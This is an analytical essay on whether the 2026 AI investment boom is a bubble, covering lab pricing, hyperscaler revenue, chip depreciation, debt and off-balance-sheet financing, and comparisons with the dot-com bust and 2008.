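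Wang and Chen concluded that AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the most risk in highly valued private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and the least in the largest infrastructure companies, which had real revenue and high margins.

This is a sensible reading of other people's evidence, but the paper only describes how a researcher could apply the methods to AI shares and reports no results from doing so. The paper also predates the sell-off by six months. The later falls only partly fit this reading. Neoclouds lost the most, as it would suggest, but Nvidia also fell steeply, even though its profits were real.

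The tests have a deeper problem with AI, which is that they can't distinguish a bubble from a price rise driven by explosive profits. Nvidia's soaring share price, for instance, could have been keeping up with revenue. One way around this is to test the P/E instead of the price. For the S&P 500 in 2026, such a test would have found little, since the index's forward P/E fell from 22.0 in January to about 19 at the October record. But the forward P/E depends on earnings forecasts, and if those were too high, the bubble would be in the earnings and a test of the P/E would miss it.

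## Can the companies paying for AI keep the profits?

A technology can make its users much richer while the companies that built it earn little. Suppose an AI tool saves a law firm $1,000 a month and costs its developer $50 a month to run. If only one company can supply such a tool, it can charge close to $1,000. If five companies sell equally good ones, they will undercut each other until the price approaches $50, and the law firm will keep most of the savings.

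Much of the bearish case depends on this distinction. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, warned that investors were right about the internet's economic potential 25 years ago but many of them still lost money (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*).

The prospects differ between the labs that sell models, the hyperscalers that rent out computers to run them, and the chipmakers that supply the hardware. The labs pay the hyperscalers, which pay the chipmakers. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $70 of that for computing, the two companies report $170 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry. In the long run, money from outside has to cover all of the industry's costs, including the chips.

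### Why the labs may struggle to charge much

Furman told Krugman that AI didn't look like Google Search or Facebook, where everyone needed to use the leading service. Google ended up with about 90% of searches. But a customer who finds Claude too expensive, he said, can ask it what to do and get a recommendation to try ChatGPT, plus a file to upload there. He compared better models to cars that can go 1,000 miles an hour instead of 200, which racing drivers want but most people don't need.

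The leading AI companies also face cheap competitors. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run it. Krugman wrote that Chinese open-weight models can do most of what the leading models can for much less money. Baker pointed out that a company that runs one on its own computers also keeps its data to itself.

The shorter a lab's lead, the less time it has to charge a premium. If a model costs $3 billion to develop and a free one matches it after three months, the lab has to earn about $1 billion a month above the model's running costs during those three months to recover what it spent. The lab can keep the customers who always want the best model by releasing a better one before then, but it also has to pay to develop that one.

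Baker makes the argument by comparing prices, which he got from Google's Gemini. Leading US models cost $10 to $40 per million tokens of output, while top Chinese models cost $0.28 to $6. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens would fill about 75 papers of 20 pages each. Writing all 75 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash would cost 47 cents.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, for 50 cents per million output tokens. But Baker calculated that to earn $500 billion a year at that price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens, enough for about 75 trillion papers. He doesn't believe so much demand can exist. Even $500 billion would fall short of what he thinks the two labs need to break even, which is at least $1 trillion a year and more likely $1.5 trillion (Baker 2026, *On the Money*).

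His arithmetic is right, but papers are a misleading unit. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than appear in their final output. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that an agent can use almost 100,000 tokens before it produces any answer on a job such as setting up a way to track a competitor's announcements, a figure the fund manager Roger Montgomery cited in an opinion piece published by Morningstar. At 50 cents per million tokens, such a job costs about five cents, so generating $500 billion a year would require a billion people to each run about 27 a day. The real number would be higher, because many of an agent's tokens are input, which costs less. That is an enormous amount of work, but it is much easier to imagine than 75 trillion papers because companies can run agents automatically and around the clock.

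Some customers have begun to economize. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months, mainly on Anthropic's coding tool, and its chief operating officer said in May that this hadn't led to more useful features for consumers, according to Montgomery. AT&T is moving more of its work to open models, Bernstein and Cummings noted.

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence on the other side. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the leaked prospectus for its share offering. By the second quarter of 2026 it was running at more than $65 billion a year, as Peck (2026) reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. Cheaper models were already available, so many customers evidently thought Anthropic's were worth the extra money. Part of that revenue probably came from experiments like Uber's, which may not last.

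The prospectus was less encouraging about margins. Bernstein and Cummings calculated that Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and that OpenAI lost $1.60. Both figures are more than double Uber's loss per dollar in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999.

A year-old loss is a poor guide to a company that has grown so quickly, though. Anthropic's total costs in 2025 were about $12.7 billion, a fifth of the annual rate its revenue had reached by mid-2026. Its costs have soared since, but it has told investors to expect some profitable quarters. Slowing growth is a bigger worry, because the labs need rapid growth to pay for the computing power they have agreed to rent. Baker wrote that their revenue growth had slowed sharply since the second quarter.

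### Do hyperscalers and chipmakers need the labs to succeed?

Writing about the hyperscalers, Krugman warned that investors who expect future Microsofts may get future WorldComs. His argument is more convincing for OpenAI than for Microsoft or Google, because his main evidence is competition from cheap models, which hurts the labs most directly. Cheap models still have to run on computers, which the hyperscalers can provide. Most hyperscalers also have very profitable older businesses, and Krugman includes Microsoft and Google among his examples of companies with durable monopolies.

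Cheaper AI could even increase spending on computing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, made this point on a Brookings Institution podcast, which 许 summarized in *史上最大投资潮* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. If the price of a task falls by 90% and people run 20 times as many tasks, total spending doubles. If they run only five times as many, spending halves. Whether total spending rises or falls matters more to a hyperscaler than whose model people use.

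So far the hyperscalers' cloud businesses are growing fast. Before their third-quarter reports, annual growth was 37% at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft's Azure and 82% at Google, according to *The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*, a post on the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog. The post calculated that AI revenue would have to rise ninefold in five years, from about $150 billion to $1.35 trillion, or 55% a year. If the cloud businesses' growth rates held for five years, Amazon's would become 4.8 times as large, Microsoft's 6 times and Google's 20 times. Only Google's would reach the ninefold increase, and growth that fast rarely lasts. These rates cover the whole cloud business, including ordinary data storage, so they may understate the growth of AI.

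But much of this growth comes from the labs. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI supply 73% of Amazon's AI revenue, as Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, reports in *The AI Demand Bubble* on his site Where's Your Ed At. If both labs halved their spending with Amazon, its AI revenue would fall by more than a third. Hyperscalers could rent the same computers to other customers, but perhaps at lower prices. The hyperscalers' cloud growth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly repeats the evidence from the labs' own growth.

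The return on a hyperscaler's total investment is also a poor measure of whether its new data centers are profitable, because it includes profits from advertising and online shopping. *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning* (Johnston, 2026) cited strong returns of this kind as a sign that the boom was still at an early stage.

Nvidia earns its money when it sells chips, so it doesn't have to wait for data centers to pay off. Its soaring revenue shows that its customers expect AI to be profitable, but not that it is. Three customers account for 54% of that revenue, according to Where's Your Ed At's *AI is slowing down*, so Nvidia could lose a lot of money if a few companies changed their minds. Early in 2026 Baker calculated that for investors to get a return of 15% or 20% a year from Nvidia's shares, the company would have to earn 25% or 30% of all corporate profits by 2036, which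 he found far-fetched. If the share price falls, the profits needed for those returns fall in proportion.

### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Bernstein and Cummings calculated how much future revenue six companies would need to repay the roughly $1.2 trillion they had spent on AI since 2024. They counted a dollar earned later as worth less than a dollar earned now. The companies would need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years to break even, including a normal return for lenders and shareholders, and $3.8 trillion to earn as much as their existing businesses do.

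Both sums far exceed the roughly $900 billion gap between what the companies had spent and what they had earned. Revenue also has to cover running costs, taxes and the return on the money invested, so $1 of revenue repays much less than $1 of investment.

The companies would need to earn $520–850 billion in the next year alone, three to four and a half times what Bernstein and Cummings estimate they earned this year (implying about $180 billion). The requirement rises so quickly because the chips lose their value within a few years.

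According to Peck's summary, the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. Tripling the present $180 billion ten times gives more than $10 quadrillion a year, many times the world's output. Bernstein and Cummings applied that growth rate only to the next year. Their claim that revenue would have to rise 13 to 45 times in six years is also hard to reconcile with their totals. Revenue of $3.8 trillion over six years averages $633 billion a year, about 3.5 times the present level.

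Future spending greatly increases the AI revenue the companies need. Bernstein and Cummings reported that the six companies are on course to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) forecasts a similar $5.3 trillion for five hyperscalers. Bernstein and Cummings calculated that the six would need $13.1–18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is roughly equal to their total revenue over the past ten years.

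Other researchers have reached similar results. Callum Williams of The Economist compared several estimates and found that they clustered between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. Bernstein and Cummings described this as five to six times current revenue, which implies that the industry already earns about $500 billion, far more than the $180 billion in their own estimate. The difference changes how hard the target looks:

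| AI revenue in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to reach $2.4 trillion in 2030 | To reach $3.0 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $180 billion | 91% | 102% |
| $500 billion | 48% | 57% |

The lower rates are within the range of recent cloud growth, while the higher ones would require revenue to double almost every year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much AI revenue they are starting from, because the largest of them don't report it separately. In March, Tunguz (2026) estimated that hyperscalers were spending $12 on AI infrastructure for every $1 of AI revenue. That ratio implies AI revenue of about $48 billion, given his figure of $575 billion for the year's capital expenditure.

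The Brookings paper that Bernstein mentioned to Krugman is probably Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*. It estimates the cost of U.S. construction, not the revenue needed to pay for it. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and to have another 118 under construction. He estimates a total cost of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year, compared with 2.2% for railroads at their peak.

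These figures depend heavily on how many of the planned data centers companies actually build. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh had estimated $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP. 许 reports that he doesn't conclude that AI is a bubble.

People have been doing this kind of arithmetic for years, and demand has often been higher than they expected. When the venture firm Sequoia Capital published *AI's $600B Question* in 2024, OpenAI's revenue was $3.4 billion. It's now running at about 15 times that. The gap has persisted because spending grew quickly too. Switzer's *The scary numbers* quotes an earlier JPMorgan estimate that the industry needed about $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on investments through 2030, equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. More recent estimates of the revenue needed are about four times as high.

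### Azhar's case that AI is a boom

Azeem Azhar, the analyst whose arguments made Krugman hesitate, accepts that revenue is far behind spending. He thinks this can happen in a healthy boom as well as a bubble, but that in a boom profits eventually catch up with prices.

To tell them apart early, Azhar follows five gauges, which he tested on past booms and busts:

- strain on the economy
- strain on the industry, meaning how far investment exceeds revenue
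- growth in revenue
- valuations
- the quality of funding

*AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025) describes a set of gauges for judging whether AI is a bubble. One gauge in the red zone still means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In November 2025 only industry strain was red, with AI revenue covering about a sixth of investment. Revenue was growing well, valuations were far below dot-com levels, and the companies still had steady cash flow.

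A year later the picture is more mixed. The $180 billion of revenue implied by Bernstein and Cummings is a little over a fifth of the more than $800 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects five hyperscalers to invest in 2026, so the first red gauge would probably still be red. Funding looks worse, because the hyperscalers now invest more cash than their operations bring in. Valuations have become less of a concern, at least relative to forecast profits. Under Azhar's rule, this combination probably means caution, but it would point to a bubble if the labs' slower growth turned the revenue gauge red too.

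Goldman Sachs found in September that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was below what they needed to break even, but was more hopeful that they would eventually earn a return, Peck reported. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimated how large a boom would justify the companies' spending. In their model, it would have to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This indicates how large a boom managers are betting on, but they could be wrong. Even if it arrives, competition could pass most of the gains to customers.

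### How much depends on the life of a chip?

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter most:

yearly revenue needed = spending × (depreciation rate + required return) / operating margin before depreciation

The depreciation rate is the share of the investment that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If equipment lasts five years, the rate is 20%. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs.

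Take the $1.2 trillion that the six companies have spent, and assume a required return of 10%, a margin of 60% and a life of five years for everything they bought:

- Depreciation and the required return come to 30% of $1.2 trillion, or $360 billion a year.
- $360 billion ÷ 0.6 = $600 billion of revenue a year.

This is within Bernstein and Cummings's range for the next year. But buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. If the other third lasts 20 years, the companies need $500 billion.

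| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue needed if everything wears out with the chips | If a third of the spending lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1,200 billion | $900 billion |
| 3 years | $867 billion | $678 billion |
| 4 years | $700 billion | $567 billion |
| 5 years | $600 billion | $500 billion |
| 6 years | $533 billion | $456 billion |
| 8 years | $450 billion | $400 billion |

In the more realistic last column, chips that last three years instead of six raise the revenue needed by almost half. The required return matters much less, since lowering it from 10% to 8% reduces the five-year figure only from $500 billion to $460 billion. The margin matters as much as chip life. At a 40% margin, the companies would need $750 billion. If price competition forces hyperscalers to cut their prices, their margins shrink and they need more sales to pay for the same equipment.

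The formula slightly overstates how much the companies need, because it charges the full 10% on the original price every year, even after depreciation has recovered part of the money. If the companies repaid the $1.2 trillion like a five-year loan at 10%, they would need about $528 billion a year instead of $600 billion. The $600 billion also covers only past spending. For the $5.7 trillion planned for 2026–2030, the formula gives about $2.4 trillion a year, assuming that chips last five years and buildings last longer. That is the bottom of Williams's range.

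Technology companies generally assume that their AI chips will last five or six years. The economist Servaas Storm argues that these specialized chips risk becoming obsolete within two or three. A company that buys $100 billion of chips records a cost of about $17 billion a year if it assumes they last six years, but about $33 billion if it assumes three. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 crash, accused hyperscalers in 2025 of overstating chip lives to report higher profits, Nolan noted. Burry estimated that this would inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

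A working chip can reach the end of its useful life if newer chips do the same work so much more cheaply that nobody will pay to rent it. Furman's point about older models may also apply to chips. If an older or smaller model is good enough for most tasks, an older chip may be good enough to run it. The labs would then find it harder to charge for their newest models, but the hyperscalers would have more years to earn back what they paid for their chips.

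## How far the boom depends on borrowed money

A company that borrows to build a data center has to pay its lenders on fixed dates even if customers haven't come yet, while one that builds out of its own profits can wait. In 2025 the hyperscalers paid for most of their AI spending with cash from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. In 2026 their AI spending outgrew that cash, and they borrowed much of the difference.

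The companies behind the boom still pay for most of it themselves. Bank of America estimated that eight of them, including Microsoft and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, will collect $3.3 trillion from their operations between 2026 and 2028 and spend $3.7 trillion on long-lived assets, according to *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* (2026) by the news site Wallstreetcn. Operations would cover 89% of the spending and leave a gap of $400 billion. But if operations bring in 10% less than expected, the gap grows to $730 billion.

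The combined figure also doesn't show how much the companies differ. Bank of America estimated that the eight companies would need a total of $1.2–1.5 trillion in outside money by 2030, well above their combined shortfall, presumably in part because Oracle can't use Microsoft's spare cash.

### From profits to bonds and private loans

If a company collects $100 billion from its operations and spends $120 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is −$20 billion. It has to cover the shortfall by borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on its savings.

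Amazon's free cash flow was −$42.4 billion in the twelve months to 30 September, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion this year, and analysts expect more than $300 billion in 2027. Among the main hyperscalers, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow when Bank of America made its estimates.

A company can be profitable even when its free cash flow is negative. Amazon pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so it can report healthy profits while it borrows heavily.

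Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted this in January. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) said that AI companies would have to turn from operating cash to debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing role. Private credit consists of loans from investment funds and insurers, and unlike bonds, these loans don't trade on public markets.

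Amazon sold bonds in the United States in July, in a program of up to $25 billion, and its first bonds in British pounds in September. It then announced an arrangement to borrow up to $80 billion more against the hardware it buys. Amazon and Alphabet have become the biggest corporate borrowers in the euro bond market this year, according to Arise News' *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market*.

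Companies prefer debt to new shares because it's cheaper. Bank of America estimated that debt costs a hyperscaler about 5% a year after tax, while shareholders expect a return of more than 11%. On $10 billion, that is about $500 million a year instead of more than $1.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds sold this year by financially strong companies outside finance, compared with less than 6% in 2023. A smaller count on Wallstreetcn, covering AI-related debt in dollars, gives a breakdown:

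| Type of AI-related debt issued in 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds (from borrowers that rating agencies consider safe) | $259 billion | 46% |
| Private credit, direct loans and other private deals | $256 billion | 45% |
| High-yield bonds (from riskier borrowers) | $40 billion | 7% |
| Loans sold to institutional investors | $11 billion | 2% |

Almost half of the money therefore came from private deals, whose terms and prices outsiders can't easily see.

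### What the balance sheets leave out

The hyperscalers have also promised to make large payments that they don't yet report as debt. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A developer plans a data center, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease for it.
2. The developer borrows the construction money, and lenders agree because the hyperscaler has promised to pay rent.
3. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until it starts using the building.

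Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana uses a related structure. Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which owned 80%, and this kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds had a strong A+ rating but yielded 6.58%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

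The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of such promises at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Over $1 trillion of this was for leases that had not started. The rest was mainly contracts to buy things whether or not the company still needs them, and guarantees for other companies' projects. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the same group's ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, so the promises would be almost four times as large as that debt.

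That ratio makes the position look worse than it is, and the Fed warned against comparing the two directly. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years adds up to $20 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% it's worth $12.5 billion today. A company that commits to buying chips gets the chips in return. And a guarantee costs nothing unless the project gets into trouble. Still, Bank of America's similar total of $3.1 trillion had grown by $1.3 trillion in three months.

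### The European Central Bank's comparison with 2008

On 18 November, two days before the market's low, the European Central Bank (ECB) published its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). One box in it, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), compares the AI boom with earlier credit booms. The box uses company filings to add up commitments at Anthropic and the seven companies the Fed covered, and puts the total at more than $4 trillion for the second quarter of 2026. This is higher than the Fed's total partly because the two central banks used different methods and covered different companies.

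The box cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030. It reports that free cash flow has turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers, as Bank of America also found. Its central warning, which Croucher noted, is that a boom financed with debt can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. It also acknowledges that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations.

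They saw five resemblances to the years before the 2008 financial crisis:

- Companies have obligations that work like debt but don't appear as debt.
- Some revenue comes from customers whom the seller itself has financed.
- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Some loans last longer than the equipment they pay for.
- Debt is building up outside the banks.

A loan can last longer than the chips it pays for. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with a ten-year loan and repays $1 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after five years, the company still owes $5 billion and has nothing left to rent out.

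The first resemblance recalls Citigroup, which set up investment vehicles outside its balance sheet before the crisis and had to take back $49 billion of their assets in December 2007. In the ECB's bad scenario, earnings disappoint and the debt for AI construction "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". But leases will appear there anyway as data centers open, so the risk depends on whether earnings have grown by then. For example, a company that earns $100 billion a year and doubles its debt from $100 billion to $200 billion will still owe one year of earnings if its earnings also double. If its earnings don't grow, it will owe two years of earnings, and rating agencies may downgrade it.

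Any trouble would probably develop more slowly than it did in 2008. Citigroup's vehicles depended on short-term borrowing that investors could refuse to renew within weeks or months, while a hyperscaler's lease spreads its payments over many years. Hyperscalers also have very profitable older businesses, which the vehicles lacked.

### What each kind of borrower pays

If the government pays 5% interest and a company pays 6.5%, the company's credit spread is 1.5 percentage points. On $10 billion of debt, the company would pay $150 million a year more in interest than the government would.

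Investors can also insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. Someone who owns $10 million of a company's bonds might pay $200,000 a year, or 2%. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller of the swap pays the owner the missing $6 million. The price of a swap rises when investors think default is more likely. Krugman wrote on 8 November that insurance on AI companies' debt had become much more expensive.

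The strongest hyperscalers can borrow easily. An extra percentage point of interest on the $25 billion Microsoft raised in October would cost the company less than one day's profit. Amazon and Meta have very high credit ratings (AA or AA−), but the rating agency S&P has calculated that their debts are approaching the level at which it would downgrade them, Yicai reported. On 30 October, S&P changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative because it expected heavy spending to continue and saw limited ways for Meta to earn money from AI.

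Oracle pays much more. The yield of over 8.7% that Baker found on its longest-dated bonds implies a spread of roughly 3.7 points over ten-year government bonds. A rule of thumb turns a spread into a probability:

yearly chance of default ≈ credit spread / share of the money lost in a default

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, Oracle's spread implies a default risk of about 6% a year, or 27% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because the spread also compensates lenders for uncertainty and for tying up their money for decades. But few investors would have considered these odds for a company of Oracle's size a few years ago. Oracle also has less reason than its rivals to prefer debt to new shares, because borrowing costs it more. After a 21% tax deduction for interest, a yield of 8.7% costs Oracle about 6.9%, compared with about 5% for a typical hyperscaler.

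Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are weaker still, because they have no older business to pay the interest. Imagine one that buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of borrowed money:

- It rents the chips out for $5 billion a year and pays $2 billion in running costs.
- The chips last five years, so they lose $2 billion of value each year. That leaves $1 billion.
- Interest at 8% takes $640 million, which leaves a profit of $360 million.

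If the interest rate rises to 11%, the neocloud's profit falls by two-thirds, to $120 million. If the rate stays at 8% but rents fall by 10%, it loses $140 million a year. With so little room for error, it makes sense that lenders and shareholders turned against neoclouds before they turned against Amazon.

Neoclouds and other builders of AI infrastructure account for 20% of the high-yield bonds sold this year, up from 5% in 2025, according to a Wellington Management fund manager quoted by Yicai.

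| Debt | Yield | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds for Meta's Hyperion data center, rated A+ | 6.58% | October 2025 |
| AI chip financing guaranteed by Broadcom, rated A2 | 5.75% | 2026 |
| Riskier notes from the same financing, not guaranteed | 8.5% | 2026 |
| Oracle's longest-dated bonds | over 8.7% | early November 2026 |

The yields aren't strictly comparable, since the bonds have different lengths and government yields changed in between. The two Broadcom rows are the most informative. The chipmaker Broadcom arranged $35 billion of debt with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and guaranteed $31 billion of it. Investors wanted a yield 2.75 percentage points higher on the part without the guarantee. Some of that difference arises because holders of the guaranteed notes get paid first, but it shows how much a borrower can save when a strong chipmaker guarantees its debt.

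### How Nvidia helps its customers pay

Nvidia supports its customers financially. It owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. It promises some neoclouds a minimum income for six years, so that lenders can count on it. For some data centers it also guarantees the equipment's resale value, paying any shortfall. SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy, is building a huge site in Ohio. OpenAI will be the tenant, and Nvidia supplies the chips and backs the lease.

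A simplified example shows what this does for Nvidia's sales:

1. A neocloud wants $10 billion of chips but has only $1 billion.
2. Nvidia buys $1 billion of the neocloud's shares and promises it an income of at least $2 billion a year for six years.
3. Because of the promise, lenders put up the other $8 billion.
4. The neocloud buys the chips, and Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue.

If customers pay the neocloud $3 billion a year, Nvidia pays nothing on its promise, and its shares in the neocloud may rise in value. If customers pay only $1.2 billion, Nvidia has to add $800 million a year, or $4.8 billion over the six years. It could also lose the $1 billion it invested.

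Critics call this circular because some of the money Nvidia receives originally came from Nvidia. In the example, that is only $1 billion of the $10 billion, so Nvidia isn't simply buying its own chips. But the lenders might not have provided their $8 billion without Nvidia's promise. This is why Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's review that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

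Many manufacturers help their customers pay. Carmakers lend money to car buyers, for example, and those sales are real. Nvidia's arrangements carry more risk because it relies heavily on a few customers, all of whom depend on the same demand. Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees when too few people wanted to rent AI chips, which is also when it would be selling fewer of them. Broadcom faces the same problem. Bank of America calculated that Broadcom could be guaranteeing about $370 billion of chip values by mid-2029 if its program grows to 20 gigawatts of computing capacity.

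Nvidia's new promise to be "disciplined and selective" about this support should reduce that danger for its own shareholders. But it's bad news for neoclouds, at least at first. Without a guarantee, they may have to borrow at rates closer to Broadcom's 8.5% than its 5.75%, and some won't be able to borrow at all. Nvidia would then sell them fewer chips, and investors could use the lost sales to better judge how much of the demand had depended on its help.

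### Sensible lenders or a credit problem?

Yardeni takes wider spreads as a sign that lenders are doing their job. Good evidence from the weeks before the November sell-off supports this view. In the Fed's data, which run to 28 October, overall corporate bond spreads were still below their long-term median. Since the spring they had barely changed for safe companies and had widened slightly for risky ones, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026), also by Yicai. Lenders were singling out particular AI borrowers and had not lost faith in companies as a whole.

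Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, described a similar pattern in Europe. She wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their own costs but had only small and temporary effects on other companies (Lagarde, 2026).

Lenders already restrained AI spending once, in July, when spreads on AI debt swung sharply and some companies put off selling bonds. Bank of America saw this as a preview of how the market corrects itself, with companies selling shares instead or building less when debt gets too expensive.

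Bernstein and the ECB worry about what happens if lenders pull back from many borrowers at once. Nothing Yardeni says about October contradicts that concern. Spreads on corporate bonds were also low in early 2007, so calm credit markets are weak evidence that lenders have judged the risks correctly. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had noticed a different warning sign. Share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets, so lenders were evidently less excited about AI than shareholders were.

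A fall in share prices could turn into losses for lenders in five steps:

1. AI shares fall, and weak companies can no longer raise much money by selling new ones.
2. Lenders see that these companies have less to fall back on, and charge more or refuse to renew loans.
3. A neocloud runs out of cash and defaults. Its lenders seize the chips and sell or rent them cheaply, which lowers rents for other neoclouds and the value of the chips that secure their loans.
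4. Lenders call on the guarantees, so the losses reach Nvidia, Broadcom and the hyperscalers. Their credit ratings suffer and they cut spending, which hurts the next borrower.
5. Funds and insurers that hold the debt write down its value. Some of them sell other assets to raise cash, and the banks that lent to them may lose money too.

The first two steps had at least begun by November, when neoclouds' share prices had collapsed and their borrowing costs had soared, but the other three are hypothetical.

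The guarantees determine how the third and fourth steps divide the losses. Suppose a neocloud defaults on an $8 billion loan and its chips turn out to be worth $5 billion. Without a guarantee, the lenders lose $3 billion. If Nvidia has guaranteed that the chips will be worth $7 billion, it pays $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. Guarantees protect lenders from small failures, but if many borrowers defaulted at once, the same few guarantors would have to pay.

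### Who would bear the losses?

The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (investment companies that lend mainly to smaller businesses) hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Much of the risk passes through them to people who are saving for retirement or have life insurance.

The business development companies were already under some strain. Yicai, citing the Fed's findings, reported that their prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. These limits prevent a rush of forced sales, but savers may be unable to get their money when they want it.

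Banks are less exposed, but they could still lose money. The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and electricity utilities. Most of that would survive a bad year for AI, since people would still pay for electricity. The ECB doesn't consider European banks' direct exposure material, but it warned that losses could reach them through the funds and insurers they deal with.

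Some lenders have also borrowed the money they invest. "There's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors," said Tobias Adrian, then head of the International Monetary Fund's capital markets department, in ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. If a fund lends out $100 million from its investors and another $100 million it has borrowed, a 10% fall in the value of its loans costs its investors 20% of their money.

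The economist Torsten Slok is less worried about who holds the debt. In a paper for an ECB conference, Slok (2026) argued that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are steadier lenders than banks, whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. He thinks a data center with a useful life of 20 years suits a pension fund that has to pay pensions 20 years from now.

Slok is right that a pension fund can't suffer a bank run. But only part of a data center lasts 20 years, and the computing equipment, which makes up most of the cost, becomes obsolete much sooner. Patient lenders can wait out a temporary fall in prices, but waiting won't restore the value of obsolete chips. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect fewer panics than in 2008, but a much weaker reason to expect smaller losses.

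Poor information could make a panic even more likely. Barr warned that when investors' mood changes, hidden risks "can exacerbate selloffs" because nobody knows who will have to pay. Of the 23 market professionals the Fed surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

It's less clear what lenders did during the sell-off. The Fed's data stop before it began in earnest, and the ECB published its review before the low of 20 November, so neither shows whether credit spreads narrowed when shares rebounded. The rebound in shares is poor evidence of what happened in credit markets. Nvidia's shares jumped when Jensen Huang returned, but his return didn't give any neocloud more cash to pay its interest. Interest rates will matter more to the neoclouds. Zandi warned in the autumn that AI might be the first part of the economy to get into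 trouble if rates stayed at or above their level then for more than a quarter or two.

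## How close the comparison with the dot-com bust is

The dot-com bust was two busts, and AI could repeat one without the other. Internet shares collapsed between March 2000 and October 2002, after investors had bid them up to prices the companies could not earn enough to justify. Telecom companies had also borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and many went bankrupt because too few customers needed it. Econofact, which publishes economists' explanations of policy questions, also distinguishes a bubble in share prices from an overbuild of infrastructure.

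### What happened from 2000 to 2002

The Nasdaq Composite more than doubled in the year before its peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. It reached its low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. The fall was 77.9%, according to Reuters' *Factbox* on past bear markets, not the 70% Krugman gave. The same percentage fall from the October 2026 record would take the index to about 6,090, its level in 2017.

Indexes with a smaller share of technology stocks fell less. Between the same two dates, the Dow lost 27% and the S&P 500 lost 44%, according to AP (2013). The S&P 500 peaked two weeks after the Nasdaq and lost 49% from that peak. The Nasdaq didn't set a new record until 23 April 2015, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*.

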